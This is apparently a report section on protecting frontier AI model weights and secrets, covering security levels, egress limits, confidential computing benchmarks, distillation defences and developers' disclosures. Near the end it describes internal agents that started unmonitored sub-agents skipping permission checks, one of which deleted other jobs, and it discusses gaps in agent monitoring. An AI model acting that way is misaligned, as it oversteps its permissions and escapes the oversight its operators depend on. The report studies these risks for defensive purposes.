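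The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were the most controversial.

Two of these disputes matter especially for internal testing. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts were as sharply divided over egress limits, which some found extremely useful and nearly painless and others expected to achieve little and severely harm legitimate work. To resolve these disputes, RAND proposes a better interface that would let researchers query or retrain a model without being able to copy it. That seems right for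 many experiments, and it would make the number of researchers with access less important.

### Why nobody could buy SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could reach SL5. Off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. One missing piece was a device that runs a model and returns its answers but never releases its weights, similar to the modules that already guard cryptographic keys. RAND thought developing the necessary measures might take about five years and would probably require help from national security agencies.

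A model used only inside the company avoids part of this problem because it does not have to serve the public over the internet. RAND's SL5 design isolates the weights completely except in production use. However, internal agents often need to search the web or download software, and each of those connections would weaken the isolation.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since tried to turn SL5 into something a company could build. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. The group published this preliminary draft in March and updated it in June. It hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

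The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Many high-security organisations already follow the catalogue, so they can see what SL5 would add. The draft is not a government standard, and NIST has a separate project to adapt the catalogue to AI systems.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly concerns a developer that is close to automating AI research and therefore gains most from using its models internally, as Stix and colleagues also argued. Thiergart and colleagues consulted staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but the people listed in the acknowledgements do not necessarily endorse the standard.

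### One research cluster at two levels

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a helpful-only model has hidden hacking skills. She plans to retrain it on examples of exploits, examine its internals, and run it against realistic targets.

At SL3, she can do most of this from her desk. An interface lets her prompt and retrain the model but makes the weights hard to copy. A colleague has to approve the more sensitive steps, and people and software watch for unusual activity. RAND's SL3 list also includes avoiding interactions that bypass monitoring or constraints, which on a strict reading could rule out some work with helpful-only models. Otherwise, she can download a public dataset, rewrite her analysis and have a new result the same day.

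Under the draft standard for SL5, the cluster has no connection to outside networks. Staff enter a shielded, normally windowless room through a pair of interlocking doors. Someone with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances must escort anyone who lacks it and log what they do. Even people with that clearance can't be in the room alone.

The machines that hold the weights are in a "weight enclave", an even more isolated part of the network that runs only tested and cryptographically signed code. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding there. A researcher who studies the model's internal workings and wants to follow up on something odd with another measurement has to write new code, submit it for testing and wait for a signature before running it. This rule would probably slow such researchers more than any other, because they often try one small thing after another.

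She also can't work from home, install a new software library on the spot or test the model on a live website. If a file she needs to send from the enclave to another site exceeds the egress limit, someone has to carry it there on an encrypted drive.

The draft creates an odder problem for safety testers. All data from outside must wait in a separate area while software screens it for poisoned training data, adversarial examples and "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Testers use these things every day. If a tester tries to import a public collection of jailbreaks, the screening should quarantine it until a person reviews it. She could write her own attacks inside the network instead, but she would have to reinvent much of what outsiders already know.

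Thiergart and colleagues tried to leave room for experiments. Outside the enclave but on the isolated network, code can run in confined environments without full human review, mainly so that models can do their own research. A study that needs only a model's answers could presumably run at close to its normal speed.

The strict rules apply to "covered models", those that cross a capability threshold set by the company. The company has to test a new model to learn whether it needs SL5 protection. If it runs the tests under SL3, a spy may copy the weights before they are finished. If it puts every new model in the enclave first, testing will take longer, even though most of the models won't need that protection.

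### Why preparation takes years

The first draft focuses on measures that a company cannot add quickly. Its secure areas follow US intelligence agencies' construction rules, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding that keeps radio signals in. Builders have to include most of this from the start, so a company that finishes an ordinary data centre in 2027 can't quickly convert it to SL5 in 2028.

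AI chips also do not yet meet SL5, which calls for them to protect the weights even after an attacker takes over the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, and customers can influence them only while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

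Staff security may be the hardest part. The draft calls for interviewing candidates for the top clearances and their references, monitoring staff intensively, and placing restrictions on people after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. They also leave open whether a developer could still train one model across several sites if it had to move large amounts of data by courier.

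The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a sensible compromise, because shielded walls and better chips barely inconvenience researchers until the company also imposes the rules on coding, access and imported data. A regulator could require the slow preparations early and leave the most restrictive rules until a model's capabilities justify them. But companies might then spend heavily on buildings designed for version 0.1 of a standard that its authors expect to change significantly.

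The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists prototypes and proposals for research partnerships with government agencies among the group's planned outputs. Whether the government would be a capable partner is uncertain. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). An account on a Russian security news site emphasized the complaint that intelligence agencies do too little to protect private companies from Chinese espionage (Antipov 2026, *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы*).

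The testimony supports RAND's concern that developers will not get enough help by default, but it is the opinion of former officials and adds no known case of stolen weights. A month earlier, witnesses before the House Select Committee on China had similarly described decades of technology theft, while others at the hearing warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). That warning is relevant to staff vetting because rules meant to catch Chinese spies could easily lead to suspicion of anyone with family in China.

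### How far to trust the experts

RAND's scores are estimates, not measured break-in rates. RAND had good reason not to rely on known cases alone, since many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. But outsiders can't check what these experts know, and the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes. The estimates are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, where the proposed security measures would restrict researchers the most.

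An expert's background may also affect the answer. In a follow-up project at RAND, some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, but most people from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states. Those from the intelligence community may know about attacks the others haven't seen, or they may just be used to working in such rooms.

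*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses a large gap in the original scale, which covers only weights. It lists 44 ways to obtain algorithmic secrets, based on a workshop and interviews with twenty experts. Six are new, including approaching former employees and drawing information out of someone in conversation. The method differed slightly from the one used for weights. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought the attack was possible, not that they expected it to succeed most of the time.

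Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five separate levels for secrets. The upper levels intrude much further into employees' daily lives because secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and memories, while weights can stay in a few guarded places. At the fourth level, the company restricts international travel, reviews what employees publish and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At the fifth, nobody may work on the most sensitive secrets remotely, and the company might provide living quarters on site.

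They suggest that a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. For testing, this seems much better than level 4 for both, since researchers could still discuss a model's strange behaviour with colleagues on other teams. Because the two levels can differ, a law requiring "SL4" would be ambiguous unless it named what the company must protect. The draft SL5 standard adds to the confusion by covering secrets and model outputs as well as weights.

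AI may also have made RAND's classes of attacker out of date, because RAND defined them by people, time and money, and a capable model can replace some of each. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI expects such attacks to become more common as models get better at hacking.

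RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Finding zero-days was not among them, but two years later Mythos Preview was unusually good at it. RAND's experts gave OC3 and OC4 attackers only a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding with distillation. That estimate also looks dated, because by 2026 Chinese companies were collecting Claude's answers by the million, though how much this helped them is still unclear.

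AI will blur some boundaries between types of attacker more than others. It can supply skill and labour, which are most of the difference between an amateur and a criminal gang, but it can't give a gang the legal cover or wiretaps that a state has. Developers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Still, if a gang with a good model could stockpile zero-days as easily as a state, SL3 would no longer be enough to stop it. A developer that wanted protection only from criminals would then need many of the measures that RAND reserved for SL4, including some of the most restrictive for researchers.

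## Calculations and tests of technical controls

Outsiders have little evidence of how well the controls on RAND's lists protect a frontier model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for instance, names ten controls on the company's weights and explains each in a sentence or two, but gives no figures for how many attacks they stop. Anyone can calculate how long it would take to copy a model's weights out under a given egress limit. Engineers have measured how much confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while processors use it, slows computation, but not how well it protects the data. Anthropic has tested whether its defences against distillation make copied models worse. The case for most of the other controls rests on their design and on expert judgement.

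### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the network that holds the weights. All outgoing traffic passes through a few gateways that count the bytes. When the total reaches the cap, the gateways slow or stop the traffic and alert the security staff. Researchers can still use the model as much as they like inside the network. The cap protects the weights because they are much larger than almost anything staff need to send out.

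Suppose a model has two trillion parameters (another word for weights) and each takes up one byte. The whole model is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabyte per second, it would take two million seconds, or about 23 days.

A company that sells access to the model has to set its cap on outgoing data high enough for customers to receive their answers. If customers receive 10 billion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, the cap must be at least 40 gigabytes a day. An attacker who used that whole allowance could copy out the weights in 50 days.

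If the model is internal, only the staff need to read its answers. If 3,000 employees read them for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, they would read 360 million words a day, or about 2.2 gigabytes at six bytes a word. Transferring the weights out at that rate would take two and a half years, and real employees read far less. Agents write much more than people can read, but most of that output is code, logs and training data for other machines, and it can stay inside the same boundary as the model.

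| Outgoing allowance | What it would permit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | A fast connection with no further cap | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | About 86 gigabytes a day | 23 days |
| 40 gigabytes a day | A public service with 10 billion output tokens | 50 days |
| 2.2 gigabytes a day | All the text that 3,000 employees could read | About 2.5 years |

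The delay only helps if someone notices the theft in time. Google took nineteen months, or about 580 days, to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. A developer that slow would need a cap below 3.5 gigabytes a day, which is feasible for the internal model in this example but not for the public service. Software that watches for a steady outflow should detect a theft much sooner. The calculation gives only the time available, so whether a particular security team would use it well remains a matter of judgement.

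The egress cap mainly hinders researchers who need to move more than text. Those who study a model's internal workings record the numbers that its layers compute as it reads each token. With 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes per token, so recording a single 1,000-token conversation would use nearly all of the daily allowance of 2.2 gigabytes. The cap hardly affects researchers whose analysis computers are inside the boundary, but it is a serious obstacle if those computers are at another site or if the company trains one model across several sites. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about egress limits.

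As Ding's theft showed, egress limits do little to protect algorithmic secrets. A cap low enough to stop ten pages of notes on a training method, which take up about 30 kilobytes, would also stop email. The tightest allowance in the table would let out 70,000 such documents a day.

The internal allowance also does little to protect a model's outputs. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the model trained on them. At 50,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts come to 2 gigabytes, which would fit within one day's allowance.

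### Hardware keys and short-lived credentials

Attackers often use fake login pages to trick people into giving them access. A hardware key, a small device that holds a secret number and never reveals it, protects against this. When an employee logs in, the website sends a new challenge, and the key signs a reply that is valid only for that site's address. If an employee falls for a fake page, the reply it collects won't work on the real site.

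After a login, the system issues a credential that the employee's software presents with each request. The sooner a credential expires, the less time a thief can use it. Anthropic requires its staff to log in again every hour for privileged access to its cloud systems. The access key that contractors obtained in April 2026 let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, or 336 hours. A key that expired after one hour would have cut that time by more than 99%, unless the same flaw let them get a new one every hour.

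Developers can also set sensitive systems to accept requests only from company-managed devices in approved network locations. A stolen pass then doesn't work from the thief's own computer.

These measures all protect access to the running model and to the systems around the weights. The case for hardware keys and device checks rests on their design, and the case for short-lived credentials rests on simple arithmetic. None of them stops an employee from misusing her authorized access.

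Hardware keys add a few seconds to each login. Requiring researchers to log in every hour is more disruptive, because an overnight test that keeps loading new versions of a model could stop after the first hour. The usual solution is to give the test its own identity, which can access only the models it needs and expires when the test finishes. Location checks prevent some work from home or while travelling, though researchers can do most of their writing and analysis without using a sensitive system.

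### Two-party approval

Two-party approval requires a researcher who wants to copy model weights to submit a request stating what she needs and why. A second employee reviews the request. If he approves it, the system opens access for a limited time and logs both names. A spy, or a hacker who has taken over one account, can't copy the weights alone.

Suppose that one in 500 employees with access is a spy or has a hijacked account. If such cases are independent, the chance that a randomly chosen requester and approver are both compromised is one in 250,000. This estimate is too optimistic, because requesters choose whom to ask and an honest approver may miss a bad request.

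Some evidence suggests that approvers stop paying attention. Claude Code prompts Anthropic's employees to review certain commands before it runs them. Anthropic judged this review weak, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and staff have become less cautious. Most users also let the application approve simple commands automatically. A request to copy weights is much more alarming than a request to run a test, so an approver would presumably take more care. But if researchers had to ask every time they loaded a model, these requests would become routine too.

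Requiring separate approval for each experiment would also take a lot of time. A researcher who compares twenty versions of a model in a day and waits fifteen minutes for each approval spends five hours waiting. If a colleague approves the whole project for a week, the researcher waits only once, for fifteen minutes. It therefore seems better to require separate approval for rare and serious actions, such as moving weights across the boundary or adding someone to the access list, and to approve everyday experiments by project. This is a judgement, because the published evidence doesn't compare the two approaches.

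### Approved programs and separate networks

A computer with an allowlist runs only programs the company has approved. Before it starts a program, it calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and checks that the number is on the list. Malware isn't on the list, so the computer won't run it, however it arrived. This mainly protects employees' accounts and whatever those accounts can access.

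How much allowlisting hinders research depends on which computers it covers. Anthropic applies it to employees' devices. Researchers write on these devices but run most experiments on servers, so they lose little beyond the freedom to try a new tool immediately. The draft SL5 standard has a similar but much more burdensome rule for the machines that hold the weights. A regulation that required only "allowlisting" could mean either rule. The supporting evidence in both cases is expert judgement.

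Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get. The company might keep its office systems, its ordinary development machines and its weights on three separate networks, with a few guarded crossings between them. Someone who takes over a laptop on the office network would still have to get through two crossings to reach the weights. Companies can also separate storage by having the cloud provider's software block attempts to save weights outside the protected area.

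Unusually, a company can test part of this control automatically. When Anthropic's engineers change the code that sets up its networks, tests can confirm that machines that should be isolated from each other cannot exchange traffic. An inspector could ask to see these tests, which would catch errors in the settings even when the plan is correct. The tests do not measure how long the barrier would hold against a skilled state attacker. The best available evidence on that is still the scores from RAND's experts.

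Separation makes some capability tests less realistic. An agent that searches the web or buys things online has to practise on copies of websites inside the network, and a copy may lack whatever would have prompted surprising behaviour. This loss of realism is acceptable for tests of hacking skill, because an agent trying out exploits should be separated from real systems anyway.

### Compartments for secrets

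To protect algorithmic secrets, companies have to limit how many people learn each one. A company divides its unpublished methods by project, keeps each project's code, documents and discussions in a separate place, and gives only named staff access.

If 1,000 researchers share everything, one hijacked account exposes all of it, much as one intrusion exposed the discussions on OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. If the company splits the researchers into twenty closed groups of 50, one account exposes only 5%. But the number of pairs of colleagues who can discuss their unpublished work also falls, from 499,500 to 24,500, or about 5% of the original number. In this simple model, splitting the researchers reduces exposure and the number of such pairs by about the same proportion.

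Real companies can do better than that because some secrets are more valuable than others. A developer could restrict access to the few training methods that gave it the largest gains and leave reports of strange model behaviour open to everyone. Testers who don't know how a model was trained may still not think to look for the faults that its training method tends to cause, and teams will repeat each other's failed experiments. The arithmetic shows the trade-off, but deciding what to restrict requires judging which secrets a competitor would most want.

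### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a message on a cable, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. On a normal server, whoever controls the machine could read them at that moment. Developers rent many of their servers from cloud companies, so that person may work for someone else. Confidential computing is meant to shut out the machine's operator, in four steps:

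1. The main processor starts a sealed virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's own operating system never receives.
2. The processor and the AI chips issue signed records of the software that they have loaded, a procedure called attestation.
3. The developer's systems check these records, and release the key to the weights only if the software is the approved version.
4. The model runs inside the sealed machine. The hardware encrypts the traffic between chips, and the operator can pass on prompts and answers without being able to read them.

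A sealed machine protects the weights from a dishonest data-centre employee, another customer on the same server or an intruder who has taken over the host. It does not protect them from a researcher the developer has allowed to use the machine, so it complements two-party approval rather than replacing it.

Three studies have measured how much confidential computing slows AI chips. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022, as it answered batches of requests while models were repeatedly swapped in and out of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) also tested one H100 but kept a single model loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with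 eight newer B200 chips and included training.

| Study | Chips | Workload | Loss from confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Batches of requests, swapping models | 31–41% lower output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% lower output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% lower output |
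| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% lower output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% lower output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model and answer length | About 3% lower output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% lower output |
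| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 11–13% more time per step |

The losses in the table are percentages of normal-mode speed. Wang and colleagues report larger figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower confidential-mode speed. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also use confidential mode as the baseline, reporting that normal mode produced 45–70% more. Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22–28% longer for the first token of an answer in confidential mode.

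### Where the slowdown comes from

The chips calculate about as fast in confidential mode as they do outside it, but sending them commands and data takes longer because the link is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the main processor to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.5. One model on standard software needed about 185 commands for each step of producing text, so the delay added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

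Most of this delay is avoidable. Engineers can record all the commands for a step in advance, so that the chip receives them as one package. In an artificial test, a step with separate commands took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, while a packaged step took only 4% longer. Software can't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between chips, which reduced the speed of those links by 10% to 18%. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so it slows down more than answering questions does. With a more compact number format, the slowdown in training rose to 24%.

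Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and presumably want to show that confidential computing adds little overhead, but they also publish their bad results and explain what caused them. Their low figures are believable for a developer with good engineers and a steady workload, such as agents that write code all day.

Capability exploration would lose more speed in confidential mode. Even the well-configured server lost 14% with answers of 256 tokens, and answers to multiple-choice tests are much shorter. Researchers who compare versions of a model keep loading new weights, and copying data from a server's main memory to a B200 was about fifteen times slower in confidential mode, so filling the chip's 183 gigabytes of memory would take 52 seconds instead of 4. Researchers who stop a model halfway through a calculation to read or change its internal values probably can't package all the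 commands in advance. These slowdowns wouldn't prevent the research, but a developer that budgets for a 3% loss would underestimate them.

Confidential mode turns off detailed profiling, which engineers use to see how a chip spends its time, because the measurements could leak protected data. It also blocks direct transfers between an AI chip and the network, so data for another server has to go through the main processor. A newer hardware standard should eventually allow direct transfers, but it was not yet available on the server Asad and Grunseid tested. They did not measure models spread over several servers. Frontier training runs use thousands of servers, so the loss in those runs may well exceed 11% to 13%.

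All these figures measure the overhead of confidential computing, not how well it protects the weights. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, a check on the software that a computer starts with. RAND's decision to require this kind of chip at SL4 is still based on a judgement about what a state would find hard to break.

### Anthropic's test of its distillation defences

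People trying to copy a model can learn a lot from its reasoning and also from an agent's remarks between actions, such as what it has just found in a file and what it will try next. Anthropic calls these remarks connector text.

Anthropic uses two defences to make this material less useful. It gives customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. On Fable 5, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, also replaces any connector text of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. Customers still get the finished work but see less of how the model did it.

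Anthropic tested defences against model copying by imitating a copier. It took base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, and trained them further on either protected or unprotected transcripts from its real traffic. It then compared how much the models had improved at coding, hacking and biology. ai.rud.is reports that the defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but that the results for biology were mixed.

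One possible explanation is that coding and hacking tasks consist of many small decisions, which the reasoning and remarks explain. More of what a copier learns about biology may be facts in the final answer, which the defences leave in place. If so, summaries will protect skills better than knowledge, and a developer worried about biological weapons would have to rely more on filters and on controlling who can use the model.

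This evidence is better than the evidence for most other controls, because Anthropic measured what a thief would gain. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. When it published the results, only Fable 5 had both defences, and a bug had weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after the model's launch.

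In June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged existing defences against distillation insufficient. By October, they had apparently improved a lot. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods reduce the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

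Cutting the copier's data by 99% does not make the copied model 99% worse. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, the copy's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs the copier gets and on the copier's computing power. Alibaba's summer campaign involved 151 million exchanges, so losing 99% of them would have left it with 1.5 million. Even at fifty exchanges per transcript, that is 30,000 transcripts, three times the minimum in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. To learn how much the October methods help, Anthropic would have to repeat the August experiment with the smaller amount of data.

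Safeguards against extracting a model's reasoning also harm legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false alarms at under 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds of wrongly blocked requests per million, and customers may have to pay for them. Outside researchers lose more because they often study a model's reasoning to find out why it misbehaved. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts this loss in exchange for preventing distillation, although he would like to see more of the reasoning himself.

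Summaries take nothing away from staff who can also read the full reasoning; the choice is harder for contractors. Mowshowitz's main worry about the stolen key to Mythos Preview was that someone had used it to distill the model, which supports showing most contractors only summaries. But a red-teamer who has made the model do something dangerous has good reason to ask for the full reasoning.

Showing customers a summary also doesn't protect the transcripts on a developer's own servers, which may contain an internal model's full reasoning. Anthropic's test suggests that the reasoning and remarks would be the most useful parts of those transcripts to someone trying to copy the model, at least for coding and hacking. A developer could therefore store them with tighter access controls and give most staff the summaries. Safety researchers would still need the originals, because they look for signs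 of deception in the reasoning.

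## What developers disclose and what outside reviewers conclude

Outsiders judging how well a frontier developer protects its models have to rely mostly on what the developer publishes. Companies' policies state how much protection they intend to give more capable models, and some companies also report on the protection they already have. Anthropic seems to publish far more about its own failures than its competitors do, so most of the known weaknesses are Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean its security is worse.

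### Security tied to capability

Most frontier developers promise more security as their models become more dangerous. They test a new model and protect it more strongly if it crosses a threshold, such as being able to help an amateur build a biological weapon. This spares researchers the strictest rules while they work on weaker models, but it makes security depend on the tests.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

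In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Delaying a release does not protect the model's weights, so a developer unsure whether a model is Critical has good reason to tighten security immediately as well as postpone the launch.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. Google also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

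Meta and xAI make less specific security promises, and outsiders can do little to check them. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would keep a high-risk model within a core research team. If a model reached critical risk, Meta would stop developing it, limit access to a few experts, and guard against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practical. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

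### Anthropic's plan and its advice to everyone else

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of the policy's four capability thresholds involve the theft of weights. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections in May 2025 for its more capable models.

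| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious research projects on security, and logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

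SL4 appears only in the right-hand column, among recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument applies more strongly to pausing than to security. A company that pauses may achieve nothing if a competitor builds the same model a month later, but a company that protects its weights has at least prevented the theft of its own model. The thief could still steal a similar model from someone else, though that is less of an option when one developer is ahead, as Anthropic may have been in August 2026 with Model 2. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it alone has a model able to automate AI research, it will delay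 development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

The recommendation on insiders would affect capability exploration most directly. Anthropic suggests an internal usage policy with compartments, controls or monitoring that even the most privileged engineers could not get around. It points out that internal tools, which researchers use to test helpful-only models, have fewer restrictions than public products. Monitoring would interfere with these tests much less than compartments would, and Anthropic leaves the choice between them open.

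Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new biological weapons in May. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he no longer takes such documents literally. He expects the developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is plainly dangerous without crossing one.

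Good tests would make this less of a problem, but Anthropic is running out of them. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. A security rule with a capability threshold works only if researchers are free to keep inventing harder tests.

### Which internal models count

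Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover every public model but only some internal ones. An internal model must be included if it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either through automated research or through misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, a model with a lot of access sabotaging the company's work). Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk.

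These criteria fit Model 2 well, but they don't mention theft, hacking or biology. A research version trained on biological data might be among the worst models to lose, yet it would not have to appear in a report unless it also raised one of the other two risks. Anthropic can include it voluntarily. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report that it had considered all its models, including those it runs only internally. The report also includes a separate assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

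Anthropic also reviews models before it uses them widely inside the company. It first ran Model 2 only in places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, this early review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mainly of discussions among senior staff, and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He welcomed the early review but suggested that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use. Guarding the weights well during the tests matters more for preventing theft than the order of these steps.

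### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

The 186-page August 2026 *Risk Report* describes weight security in an appendix. ai.rud.is lists the ten controls: egress limits, two-party approval, allowlists, hardware keys, device checks, restrictions on cloud storage, hourly logins, separate networks, checks on network location, and central monitoring for unusual activity.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of these and removed the caveats from the public version without identifying which six had them. A caveat might be trivial, such as an exception for one old server, or it might exclude half the company's chips from the control.

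The egress limit, two-party approval and monitoring matter most against someone who already has access. If caveats applied to six of the ten controls at random, the chance that all three of these would work without exceptions would be one in 30 (7 of 210 combinations). The real caveats are not random, but a reader should still assume that at least one of these three controls has a gap.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop them. Mowshowitz finds this unacceptable now that the company has Model 2, whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad.

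The company also expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding chips at cloud providers whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so attackers using AI may soon be capable of more than it can reliably stop. It accepts that blocking other ways to copy its models, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

### Agents that nobody was watching

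Anthropic's plan for the automated-research threshold includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The August report suggests that Anthropic is still some way from reaching that state.

Anthropic checks its internal agents partly by having other models read records of what they did. One monitor reads all answers with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and another reads a quarter of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the second monitor samples only 0.2%. If it sampled requests independently, it would have about an 82% chance of missing all 100 requests from an agent that made that many in this category. ai.rud.is notes that the monitoring can also be turned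 off in simple ways, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search engines and training data.

In one case, an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks it was trying to delete only its own, but can't confirm this because there is no record.

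Anthropic learned about these agents only because they broke something. An agent that quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. Extending logs to everyone would be among the less disruptive improvements for researchers, since a log doesn't stop them from running an experiment.

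### Who is a sophisticated insider?

Until May 2025, the only insider threats Anthropic explicitly excluded from ASL-3 were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Its policy at the time defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 therefore still covered ordinary employees, but not those best placed to steal a model.

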